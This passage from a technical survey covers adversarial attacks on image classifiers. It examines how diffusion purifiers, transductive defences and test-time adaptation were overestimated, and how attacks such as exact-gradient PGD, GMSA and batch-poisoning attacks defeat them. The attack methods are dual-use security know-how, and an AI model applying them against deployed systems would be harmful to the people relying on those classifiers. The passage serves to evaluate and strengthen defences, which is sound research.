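Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence with APGD and a modified form of BPDA. Ordinary BPDA uses the classifier's gradient only at the final purified image. Their version averaged the gradients at the final and intermediate images, so that the attack pushed the whole purification path towards an error. After 1,000 steps, robust accuracy was 3.7%. The static model's was 0%, so the defence helped slightly, but inference took 518 times as long.

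### Anti-adversaries

This defence changes the image to make the static model more confident in the label it already predicts. If that label is right, the change is supposed to cancel the attacker's perturbation. But if the attacker has already changed the predicted label, the defence makes the model more confident in the wrong one. Apart from rare numerical effects, the defence never changes the predicted label, so it has the same robust accuracy as the static model.

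The reported gain came from weakening the attacks. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.55, the defence might raise this to 0.99, which makes the loss nearly flat even close to the decision boundary. This hampers PGD and also Square Attack, which relies on the model's scores. Croce and colleagues instead used RayS, a black-box attack that needs only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per image, it reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as the static model's accuracy under RayS. The designers had also tried a label-only attack, but it barely worked, leaving both models at 86.0%, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%.

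Even 66.6% is too high, because APGD images computed on the static model reduced the accuracy of both models to 63.7%. The designers themselves had pointed out that such a transfer attack gets around the defence.

### AID-purifier

AID-purifier uses a second network, a discriminator, to estimate from the classifier's activations how likely an image is to be adversarial. The defence changes the image in ten steps to lower this estimate, then classifies the result. Its evaluation relied mostly on adversarial images transferred from another model.

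| Model and attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 49.3% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| With AID-purifier, transferred images | 56.0% | 32.3% | 62.0% |
| With AID-purifier, direct attack | 43.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, a direct attack with APGD and BPDA turned an apparent gain of seven to nine points into a loss of about five. On SVHN some of the gain remained, so Croce and colleagues gave the attack 1,000 steps and ten restarts. This lowered the defence's accuracy to 25.0%, still well above the static model's 10.5%.

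However, the static model was unusually weak. Standard adversarial training on SVHN gives more than 40% robust accuracy at the same budget, so a developer would do better to retrain the classifier than to add the purifier. The direct attack also used BPDA, and running it for more steps still produced new errors, so 25.0% may not be the final figure.

### Diffusion models as purifiers

Most recent work on purification uses diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. In 2022 Nie, Guo and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to the input and then has a diffusion model remove it. The noisy image is

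$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\varepsilon$$

where ε here stands for random noise, not the budget, and t* sets how much there is. With the usual noise schedule and the setting for CIFAR-10, t* = 0.1, α is about 0.90. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, compared with a perturbation of at most 8, so it largely drowns out the perturbation. The diffusion model then rebuilds the image, adding fresh noise at each of its steps. Too little noise would leave the perturbation intact, and too much would destroy what the image shows.

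A developer can put DiffPure in front of an ordinary classifier without retraining the classifier, and the first results were strong. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with 20 random runs per step, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size trained without extra data. Under BPDA+EoT, DiffPure scored 81.40%. On ImageNet at 4/255, they reported 40.93% to 44.39%, depending on the classifier.

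Ordinary backpropagation has to store the results of every denoising step, which takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Nie and colleagues therefore computed the gradient with the adjoint method, as SODEF's designers had.

### Better gradients, lower scores

Instead of using the adjoint method, Lee and Kim backpropagated directly through a shorter version of the purifier, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The resulting gradients are for a slightly different process, but they made the attack much stronger. Under PGD+EoT with 200 steps and 20 random runs per step, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shorter process. The accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, was 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% under the new attack. DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero.

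AutoAttack did worse than PGD+EoT even with the better gradients, leaving DiffPure at 63.60% robust accuracy. AutoAttack stops when the label flips, which may happen by chance in a single run of a random defence. APGD also sets its step size by checking whether the loss has risen, and random noise can make that check unreliable. These are probable explanations for AutoAttack's weaker result, but Lee and Kim did not test them. The choice of attack can also reverse the ranking of defences. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that adversarial training does better than purification under PGD+EoT, while purification does better under AutoAttack.

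Later attacks compute the exact gradient by checkpointing. The attacker stores only the image after each denoising step. During the backward pass, the attacker recomputes each step from the stored image. This roughly doubles the running time but removes the memory problem. With this method, *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% for DiffPure with 100 denoising steps, close to Lee and Kim's figure.

*ADBM* also casts doubt on how much randomness protects DiffPure. Nie and colleagues had found that DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when the denoising steps added no fresh noise, and concluded that the noise protected the classifier. With exact gradients, *ADBM* found a fall of less than five points, from 45.83% to 41.21%. Fresh noise may help a little, but most of the original 31-point difference probably arose because the attack failed.

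Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used checkpointing to compute exact gradients and measured about 42% accuracy under attack for DiffPure on 510 CIFAR-10 images. BPDA+EoT was nearly useless here, leaving accuracy at 80% to 86%. The largest drop was for a purifier built on an energy-based model. The model assigns low scores to realistic images, and the purifier changes the input over 1,500 small random steps to lower its score. Earlier evaluations had used BPDA+EoT because ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps. Exact gradients reduced the purifier's accuracy from the reported 54.9% to 6.08%. On 100 ImageNet images at 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 40.93% to 22% with one classifier and from 44.39% to 34% with another.

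### Mistakes in the exact gradients

Checkpointing is easy to get wrong. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found faults in every earlier implementation it examined. In one, a software library rounded the time values, so the backward pass ran the denoising network at slightly different times from the forward pass. Others ignored guidance, a technique in which the purifier repeatedly compares its output with the original input. The input then also affects the final label through these comparisons, and the attack needs to include that effect in its gradient.

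Omitting the guidance gradient mattered most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Without that gradient, the attacker has essentially no information about how to change the image. MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but with the gradient restored, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote over 128 purified copies of each image.

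Kassis and colleagues also tested whether attacks designed for diffusion purifiers work better than a plain attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds losses on the intermediate images. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all random runs can mislead an attack, so theirs concentrates on the runs that are easier to fool. With corrected gradients, neither idea helped much. By majority vote over ten purified copies, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 39.45% under the plain attack, 39.45% under DiffAttack and 38.28% under DiffHammer. On GDMP, DiffHammer was clearly weaker than the plain attack, leaving robust accuracy at 25.39% compared with 16.8%.

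### How to score a random defence

Some of the disagreement between these papers comes from how they score random defences. If a defence mislabels a perturbed image in 10% of runs, a single run will be right 90% of the time, ten runs will all be right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and a majority vote over ten runs will almost always be right.

Wang and colleagues argue for the strict rule because an attacker who can resubmit an image needs the defence to fail only once. The rule is reasonable for a spam filter that anyone can query, but less so for a system that sees each image once. Using the strict rule with ten runs, Kassis and colleagues measured 17.19% for DiffPure.

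The way an attack is scored can also understate robustness. *DiffAttack* reported a robust accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure. Du and colleagues reran the attack, tested each final image over 50 purifications, and got 61.57%. They warn against counting an attack as successful the first time a random run misclassifies the image.

| Evaluation of DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Gradient | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
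|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | Adjoint | Single run | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD+EoT | Shorter process | Single run | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues, APGD+EoT | Exact | Average of 50 runs | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack | Exact | Majority of 10 runs | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack | Exact | All of 10 runs | 17.2% |

The networks differ, and the test sets contain only 256 to 512 images, so differences of a few points mean little. Du and colleagues ran one attack three times on the same 60 images, and the single-run score varied from 48% to 58%. Averaging over 50 runs narrowed the range to 55% to 58%. All these scores are higher than the 42% on the larger set, so the small sample may also have introduced error.

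Excluding results under the strict rule, the later figures for DiffPure range from about 39% to 48%. An ordinary classifier scores zero at this budget, so diffusion purification seems to provide some robustness. But it provides much less than adversarial training, which it had appeared to beat.

Kassis and colleagues used an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which are harder for noise to drown out. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet, even with majority voting. The attack limits its changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of the ℓ∞ distance, so these are not robust accuracies at 8/255. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did no better, with 0.78% accuracy.

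### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Newer papers partly apply these lessons. *NADD* (2026) describes a diffusion purifier that uses only 38 steps on CIFAR-10, few enough to make computing full gradients feasible. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) states that AutoAttack tends to overestimate diffusion defences, and uses PGD with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 random runs per step. *TARO* (2026) tests the smooth attack, which reduces DiffPure with a newer diffusion model to 0.0%, and reports that its own purifier is substantially more robust.

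The computation needed still deters some evaluators from using exact gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that one successful attack on a diffusion purifier occupied two A100 GPUs for two days. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (October 2026) still used BPDA+EoT because backpropagating through the purifier was too demanding. Audio may behave differently from images, but on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA+EoT was about twice its accuracy under exact gradients.

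Simple purifiers are also still in use, and BPDA is often enough for these. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. Against an attacker who didn't know the defence, JPEG compression gave 40.0% accuracy and added noise gave 39.6%. Attacking through the defence, with BPDA for the compression and two noise draws per step for the added noise, lowered these to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are far larger than the resulting uncertainty.

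## Why a model retrained on the test batch gives the attacker no fixed target

Most purifiers treat each image separately, so the attacker can keep running the defence and improve one perturbation at a time. This is much harder against a transductive defence, which trains its final model only after receiving the whole perturbed batch. Changing one image can then change the label the model predicts for another.

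### The one-round game

Chen and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on transduction, describe the contest as a game with one round:

1. The defender may train a base model on labelled training data.
2. The attacker receives a batch of clean test images with their labels, perturbs each image within the budget, and sends the images to the defender without the labels.
3. The defender learns a new model from the perturbed images, the training data and the base model.
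4. A referee scores the new model on the same perturbed images.

The attacker knows everything about the defence except its private randomness. If D is the training data, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta_1\|,\dots,\|\delta_n\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L_a\big(F^*(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F^*\in\arg\min_F L_d\big(F,D,\{x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n\}\big)$$

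L_a is the attacker's loss, which is high when the model is wrong, and L_d is the loss the defender minimises. L_d doesn't include the test labels because the defender never sees them. This is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation (the defender's training) is a constraint in another.

Against a fixed model, the attacker can find the worst perturbation for each image separately and add up the errors. When the model is retrained on the test batch, every perturbation affects the retrained model F*, so the attacker has to choose them all together.

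### A threshold that moves with the batch

Suppose the test points are −1, −1, 1 and 1, the correct label is the sign of the clean point, and the budget is 0.7. The defender sets its threshold at the mean of the batch and labels everything above it positive. The static model keeps its threshold at zero.

| Batch the attacker sends | Mean | Errors with the threshold at the mean | Errors with the threshold at zero |
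|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1, 1 (clean) | 0 | None | None |
| −0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | None | None |
| −0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 1.7 | 0.35 | The third point | None |

An ordinary attack pushes every point towards zero, which leaves the mean at zero and causes no error. The last batch differs only in its fourth point, which the attacker has moved away from zero. This raises the mean to 0.35, so the defence labels the third point negative.

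The attacker can't cause two errors, because that would require either all four points to lie on the same side of their mean or a negative point to lie above a positive one. The defence's true robust accuracy is therefore 75%, while the static model's is 100% because no point can reach zero. Adaptation has made the classifier less robust, and the ordinary attack doesn't reveal this.

The fourth point is safer at 1.7 than at 1, so the attacker has given up on that point to break another. An attack that tries to raise the loss on every point is unlikely to do this, even with exact gradients. A small increase in the mean hurts the two positive points and helps the two negative ones by the same amount, so the effects cancel. If PGD starts from the clean batch and follows the total loss, it moves all four points towards zero and finds no successful attack.

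### Three difficulties for the attacker

The first difficulty is that training has no usable derivative. In the example, raising one point by 0.4 raises the threshold by 0.1, but no similar formula gives the effect of one image on a retrained neural network. Chen and colleagues argue that BPDA doesn't help, because learning from a batch is much more complex than the purifiers BPDA was designed for. Approximations of neural-network training exist, but not for training on unlabelled test data. The missing derivative matters less when a defence makes only one small update, because the attacker may be able to differentiate through that update or ignore it.

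Changing the attacked images also changes the model they must fool, so an attack that would succeed against the last model may fail against the next. Suppose the attacker has sent the last batch in the table and learns that the threshold was 0.35. Against that threshold, moving the fourth point to 0.3 as well would make both positive points wrong. But the new batch has a mean of zero, so the defence labels every point correctly.

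Finally, retraining on the same batch may give a different model each time, because training often starts from random parameters and adversarial training may also start each perturbation at random. Suppose the defender adds a random offset, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, to the mean after receiving the batch. For the last batch in the table, the threshold is then between 0.25 and 0.45, and the third point is wrong only if the threshold is above 0.3. The attack works 75% of the time, so one simulated run isn't enough to judge it. GMSA, the attack that Chen and colleagues propose, searches for a batch that fools many simulated models at once.

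### What "evaluated with AutoAttack" can mean

A paper that reports a transductive defence's robust accuracy under AutoAttack may have used either of two procedures.

One option is a transfer attack from the static model, but this doesn't account for how the images affect the defender's training. In the four-point example, AutoAttack would fail on every point and return the clean batch, so the defence would score 100%.

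The other is to run AutoAttack through the adapting module, treating the whole defence as a classifier that adapts to the current images each time AutoAttack queries it. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) introduced DENT, which updates some of the model's normalisation parameters to make its predictions more confident, and evaluated it this way.

When Chen and colleagues compared the two procedures on DENT with seven different networks, the attack through the module gave robust accuracies 14 to 21 points higher than the transfer attack. The attack through the module has more information because it takes the adaptation into account, so it should not find fewer errors, and its search was probably failing.

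There are several likely reasons. AutoAttack's step-size rule compares losses from different steps as if the same model had produced them. The batch also shrinks as the attack succeeds, and an image that causes an error in one batch may not do so in the final one. DENT pushes predictions away from the decision boundary at every query, which interferes with an attack that has to move them across it.

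Neither procedure solves the bilevel problem. The transfer attack fixes the model before choosing the perturbations, while the attack through the module lets the model change but uses a search method designed for a fixed model.

### What a threat model has to state

A transductive defence's score also depends on the rules set for the attacker and defender, which papers don't always state. Chen and colleagues identify several that earlier work had left unclear.

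Private randomness helps the defender. In the random-offset example, an attacker who knew the offset could always cause an error by sending the last batch in the table when the offset is positive and its mirror image (−1.7, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3) when it is negative. If the attacker doesn't know the offset, the attack fails a quarter of the time.

When there are several rounds, seeing the model the defender has stored between them helps the attacker, because the defender's private randomness makes that model hard to reconstruct reliably by simulation. DENT restarts from the original model for every batch, so it has no stored state to leak. Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) does keep a state. For each test image, it takes the model left over from the previous image and trains it further on the most similar examples from a set of clean and adversarial training images.

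RMC's designers tested an attack on the model from the previous round. The attacker saw the defender's state but didn't account for the next update, so the attack wasn't adaptive. Chen and colleagues assume in their own tests that none of the defender's state leaks, which makes the errors they find more convincing.

The order of the data matters too. The defender has the advantage if the attacker must pass on the batches in their original order, but an attacker who can collect many inputs and rearrange them is much more dangerous. Suppose two batches each contain the points −1, −1, 1, 1, and the attacker sorts them into one negative batch and one positive batch. Moving one positive point from 1 to 1.1 raises its batch's mean to 1.025, and the defence then labels the other three points negative. Doing the same to the negative batch reduces accuracy to 25%, using only a seventh of the budget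 and leaving six of the eight points unchanged. Chen and colleagues note that all the earlier work on RMC and DENT assumed the original order.

The last choice is how much of the batch the attacker controls. In the one-round game, the attacker controls all of it, which gives the most influence over the model. In a service with many users, an attacker may control only a few inputs. This favours the defender, but the attacker can then harm other users by causing errors on their images without changing them, which is impossible with a fixed model that labels each image separately.

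### Attacks through other members of the batch

Researchers have studied this harm mostly in test-time adaptation methods designed for fog, noise or blur rather than attacks. Many of these methods change the network's batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from their inputs and divide by a standard deviation. An ordinary classifier uses a mean and standard deviation stored during training, but the adaptive methods compute them from the test batch, so each of these layers has the same weakness as the moving threshold.

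*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Distribution Invading Attack. The attacker adds a few malicious images to a batch of 200 and tries to make the model give one chosen, unperturbed image a particular wrong label. Solving the full bilevel problem would be slow, so the attack recomputes the normalisation statistics at each PGD step but ignores the defender's small parameter update. This worked about as well as including the update, and it means the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the defender uses.

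The table gives the attack's success rate on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The last column covers five methods that also update the model's parameters.

| Dataset | Malicious images out of 200 | Only the statistics adapt | Parameters adapt too |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2–25.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7–49.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 82.9–86.9% |
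| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 57.9–75.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 92.8–98.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% | 100% |

In these tests the malicious images could have any valid pixel values. With a budget of 8/255 on ImageNet-C, the attacker needed 32 malicious images to succeed nearly 100% of the time. The attack can also aim to cause as many errors as possible. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on everyone else's images from 47.8% to 79.0% when the model adapted only its statistics.

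These figures come from attacks in which the attacker knows the current model and can read every other image in the batch. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that this exaggerates the danger. A user of a cloud service normally can't see the updated model or other people's images, and every query changes the model, so the attacker can't keep testing variants against the same model. Their attacker instead trains a public copy of the original model to imitate the service's answers to the attacker's own queries. Under these restrictions, existing attacks did less damage than earlier papers had suggested, though Su and colleagues' own attack was more effective.

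Later attacks have worked within similar limits. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), the attacker can't see other users' images and doesn't know the adaptation method. The attack makes the model give a chosen label to images with a trigger, such as a small patch. It succeeds about 90% of the time and barely changes the other predictions. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems, in which many clients personalise a model at test time.

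Replacing the mean with the median is a partial remedy. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) prove in *MedBN* that a single malicious value can move a mean by any amount, while a median stays within a limited range as long as the attacker controls less than half of the values. If the attacker could move one of the four points in the example without limit, moving it to 6 would raise the mean to 1.25, and the defence would mislabel an untouched point at 1. The median, taken as halfway between the two middle points, would stay at zero. Using the median would also have stopped the original attack with a budget of 0.7. But it wouldn't help with the reordered batches, since about half of an all-positive batch is always below its median.

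MedBN uses the median only for the centre of the data. It still computes the variance as a mean of squared distances, so a single extreme value can distort the variance. It keeps the mean there because using a median lowered accuracy considerably.

Wu and colleagues instead mixed the test batch's statistics with those stored during training, and used an adversarially trained model. On ImageNet-C, this reduced the attack's success rate with 20 malicious images to about 20%. They warn that an attacker who controls more of the batch may still succeed.

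### The theoretical case for transduction

Despite these risks, there was good theoretical reason to think that seeing the test batch could help the defender. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) proved a bound that depends on the VC dimension of the set of classifiers the learner may choose from. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that these classifiers can label in every possible way. It is one for thresholds on a line that label everything to their right positive, because no such threshold can label the left of two points positive and the right one negative.

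The learner looks for a classifier that correctly labels everything within ε of each training input and gives a single label, right or wrong, to everything within ε of each perturbed test input. The clean version of a test input is within ε of the perturbed one, so the classifier gives both the same label. The attacker can therefore cause an error only where the classifier would also mislabel the clean input, and ordinary learning theory gives a bound on how often that happens.

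If d is the VC dimension and there are n training inputs and n test inputs, then with probability at least 1 − η, the share of errors on the perturbed test inputs is at most

$$\frac{d\log_2(2n)+\log_2(1/\eta)}{n}$$

With d = 10, n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the limit is about 1.5%. It holds even if the attacker has also perturbed the training inputs.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The clean training and test inputs must be independent samples from the same distribution, which rules out an attacker who sorts the data into unusual batches. The test batch must also be as large as the training set, whereas DENT adapts to 128 images at a time and RMC to one.

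Some classifier in the set must also make no errors at twice the budget, because the learner's second condition covers points up to 2ε from the clean input. The four-point example doesn't meet this requirement, since the doubled budget of 1.4 would let the attacker move 1 to −0.4 and −1 to 0.4. Montasser and colleagues give a second error bound for such cases, but it is at least twice the best classifier's error rate at 2ε. If that rate is 50%, the bound reaches 100% and gives no guarantee.

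Transduction appeared to have an advantage because the attacker has to commit to one set of perturbations for the whole batch. In the four-point example, the attacker can cause an error on any of the points, but only one at a time. An evaluator who attacked each point in turn, perturbing the others to help, and counted every success would report a robust accuracy of 0% instead of 75%.

In ordinary learning, a method that labels batches can also label a single input if some of the training data fills the rest of the batch. Montasser and colleagues show that this argument fails under attack. The method is designed for batches in which the attacker has to perturb every input, but here the training inputs are clean and the attacker can concentrate on the one input being labelled.

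In 2021, the best known guarantee for a fixed classifier required a number of training examples that grew exponentially with the VC dimension, while the number required for the transductive guarantee grew roughly linearly. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) still left open whether a fixed classifier could have a guarantee similar to the transductive one.

In August, Montasser (2026) proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that linear growth in the amount of training data is enough for a fixed classifier, provided that some classifier in the set makes no errors at the original budget, rather than at twice the budget. The method trains many robust classifiers on random samples of the training data and takes a majority vote. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved the best possible rates in *Adversarially Robust PAC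 Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, including for cases where every classifier makes some errors. Up to a constant factor, robust learning needs no more data in the worst case than ordinary learning.

A fixed classifier can label a test batch one input at a time, so the new guarantees also apply to the transductive game. They don't require a large test batch. The argument that transduction needs less data is therefore no longer convincing. Transduction may still have a computational advantage, because the 2021 learner needs only one classifier. Montasser proved that for some sets of classifiers, any method that learns a fixed classifier by repeated robust training needs a number of training runs that grows exponentially with the VC dimension.

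These results also provide little information about the networks used in practice. With 10,000 training inputs, the 2021 bound falls below 100% only if the VC dimension is less than about 700, and large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions. Determining whether a particular transductive defence is robust therefore still requires experiments with attacks that account for retraining.

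## The Greedy Model Space Attack and what it found

An attacker who can't differentiate through the defender's training can still simulate it by perturbing the batch, training a model on it as the defender would, and checking which images that model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues built two attacks on this idea in their 2021 paper on transduction.

### The Fixed Point Attack

The simpler attack alternates between the two sides of the game:

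1. Take the static model as the current model.
2. Use PGD to find the worst perturbations of the batch against the current model.
3. Train a new model on the perturbed batch, as the defender would, and record its loss on that batch.
4. Make the new model the current one and go back to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, submit the batch that had the highest loss in step 3.

With a single round, this is a transfer attack from the static model. The extra rounds are meant to reach a fixed point, which is a batch that is the worst possible one for the model it produces.

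Nothing guarantees that the attack gets there. Step 2 finds a batch that fools the previous model, but the defender then trains on that batch, and the new model may label it correctly. Suppose the batch is a single image with three possible perturbations, A, B and C, and a model mislabels the image whenever the loss is above 1:

| Perturbation | Loss on the static model | Loss after training on A | Loss after training on B |
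|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The attack starts with A, the worst perturbation for the static model. Training on A removes the error but makes the model weak against B, so the attack switches to B. Training on B brings back the weakness against A, and the attack alternates between the two for as long as it runs. Each perturbation it tries has a loss of 0 on the model trained on that perturbation, which is the model the attack has to defeat. It never tries C, because C is never the worst perturbation for the current model.

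The attack can also settle on a useless fixed point. In the earlier four-point example, PGD leaves the batch mean at zero, so the defender's threshold also stays at zero and every round produces the same harmless batch.

### Attacking every past model at once

The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) changes only step 2. It keeps the models from all the earlier rounds and looks for one batch that fools all of them. If F⁽⁰⁾, ..., F⁽ⁱ⁾ are the models so far and U′ is the perturbed batch, PGD raises one of two losses:

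$$L_{\text{AVG}}=\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i}L_a\big(F^{(j)},U'\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad L_{\text{MIN}}=\min_{0\le j\le i}L_a\big(F^{(j)},U'\big)$$

In the example, the second round of GMSA attacks both the static model and the model trained on A. The average losses are 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 2 for C, and the minimum losses are 0, 0 and 2, so both versions of GMSA choose C. If training on C lowers C's loss only to 1.5, the attack succeeds.

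The two versions can also rank perturbations differently. A perturbation with losses of 10 and 0 on two models has a higher average than one with losses of 4 and 4, but it fools only one of the models. The minimum version increases the loss on whichever model currently has the lowest loss, and in practice it chooses that model separately for each image.

GMSA relies on the fact that adversarial images often transfer. An image that fools one network tends to fool others, even when their architectures differ. All the batches in the rehearsal are within ε of the same clean batch, so the models trained on them should have a lot in common. A batch that fools all of them therefore has a good chance of fooling the model it produces itself. Chen and colleagues write this goal as

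$$\max_{U'}\ \min_{\bar U\in\mathcal N(U')}L_a\big(\Gamma(\bar U),\,U'\big)$$

where Γ(Ū) is the model the defender would train on the batch Ū, and 𝒩(U′) is a set of batches near U′. This looks harder than the original problem, in which the batch only has to fool Γ(U′). But the attacker can now hold some models fixed while changing the batch, which is the kind of problem PGD can handle. GMSA is greedy because it uses the models that happen to come up in the rehearsal and doesn't search the neighbourhood for more.

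With ten rounds of 100 steps, the Fixed Point Attack computes 1,000 gradients per image. GMSA computes 5,500, because each of its rounds attacks one more model than the last. Both attacks run the defender's training ten times.

GMSA can also miss successful attacks. It treats the past models as fixed while it changes the batch, so it never searches for perturbations that steer the training. In the four-point example, it ends with the same harmless batch as the Fixed Point Attack, and an evaluator would report 100% robust accuracy when the true figure is 75%.

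### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues ran both attacks on several defences. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. For the AutoAttack and PGD columns, they attacked a static model and transferred the resulting images to the defence. The GMSA column gives the lower accuracy from the two versions of GMSA.

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD | Fixed Point Attack | GMSA | Static model under AutoAttack |
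|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 93.1% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 90.9% | 77.9% | 71.7% | 40.8% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| DENT, adversarially trained network | 86.1% | 64.4% | 59.5% | 59.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| DANN | 89.6% | 66.6% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Transductive adversarial training | 88.5% | 72.1% | 59.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% | 45.3% |

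The RMC and DENT figures come from samples of 1,000 images, so each has a standard error of up to about 1.6 percentage points.

### RMC falls once the attacker allows for the update

The RMC defence retrains the network on the 1,024 examples nearest to each test image, as measured by features from the network's next-to-last layer. On CIFAR-10, the pool it draws from contains four adversarial images for every clean one.

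In the first row of the table, RMC with an ordinary network scored 94.2% on AutoAttack's images and 93.1% on clean ones. An attacker would have done better by leaving the images alone, which is reason to doubt the AutoAttack result even without a new attack. The transferred images probably resembled the adversarial images in RMC's pool, which were also made with PGD. The pool images carry their correct labels, so retraining on them would teach the model to classify similar images correctly.

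For the adversarially trained network, AutoAttack's output rules explain much of the high score. The static network misclassified 16.8% of the clean images, and AutoAttack failed on another 44.3%, so about 61% of the images reached RMC with no perturbation.

For the stronger attacks, Chen and colleagues sent the images one after another and simulated each update in advance, starting from their own simulation of the model so far. The Fixed Point Attack reduced accuracy to 8.5% with the ordinary network and 40.8% with the adversarially trained one, and GMSA lowered these figures by only about one point. The difference may be small because a slight change to one image leaves most of its 1,024 neighbours the same, so the retrained model hardly changes between rounds.

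The adversarially trained network was more robust without RMC. Over five runs with different random seeds, its accuracy averaged 43.6% under AutoAttack when static and 38.5% under GMSA with RMC. The standard deviations were 1.3 and 2.1 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop was much larger on MNIST, from 87.7% for the static network to 58.8% with RMC.

A variant called RMC+ was harder to beat. It regenerates the adversarial images in its pool using the current model, so the model under attack changes more between rounds. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, tested RMC+ after 100 updates, with an attacker who could see the current model. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy was 75.1% under PGD on the current model, 60.7% under the Fixed Point Attack and 4.8%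 under the minimum version of GMSA. Allowing for the update wasn't enough to defeat RMC+, and most of the drop in accuracy came from attacking many models.

### DENT falls to PGD with a better loss

The version of DENT that Chen and colleagues tested gives each image its own scale and shift parameters in the batch normalisation layers and takes six steps to make the prediction more confident.

*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* reported large gains for this version. On one adversarially trained network, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 82.3% under AutoAttack run through the adapting module. Its designers also transferred AutoAttack's images from the static model to a simpler version that shares its parameters across the batch. That version's accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 42.0% for the static model, and they concluded that the defence still benefited from moving last. In another test, they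 mixed one adversarial image with 15 clean ones, and DENT still did better than adversarial training alone.

Chen and colleagues combined DENT with seven published networks. The most robust network, shown in the table, was trained with a method that also perturbs the network's weights. Its accuracy with DENT was 78.8% when AutoAttack ran through the module and 64.4% when they transferred AutoAttack's images. But about 72% of the transferred images were clean, by the same calculation as for RMC. The remaining images were often just across the decision boundary, where a small change to the model can correct their classification.

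They therefore tried to cause confident errors by making the probability of a wrong class as high as possible. This is hard to maximise directly, so they ran PGD 14 times on each image with a loss based on differences between logits. In five runs they sought any error, each time from a different random starting point, and in the other nine they targeted each wrong class once. They kept the image with the highest wrong-class probability. Accuracy fell to 59.5%, close to the static model's 58.0%.

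This attack works without simulating DENT's update because DENT restarts from the original model for every batch and changes few parameters, so an image well past the static model's boundary is usually also past the adapted model's. The Fixed Point Attack and GMSA gave almost the same results as PGD, although they ran for only three rounds here instead of ten.

DENT's lowest accuracy under any attack was between 0.6 points below and 2.4 points above the static model's on the seven networks. It was higher on six of them, so DENT may provide a small benefit. However, the static figures come from AutoAttack and the DENT figures from PGD, which may be the weaker attack.

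### DENT with reordered data

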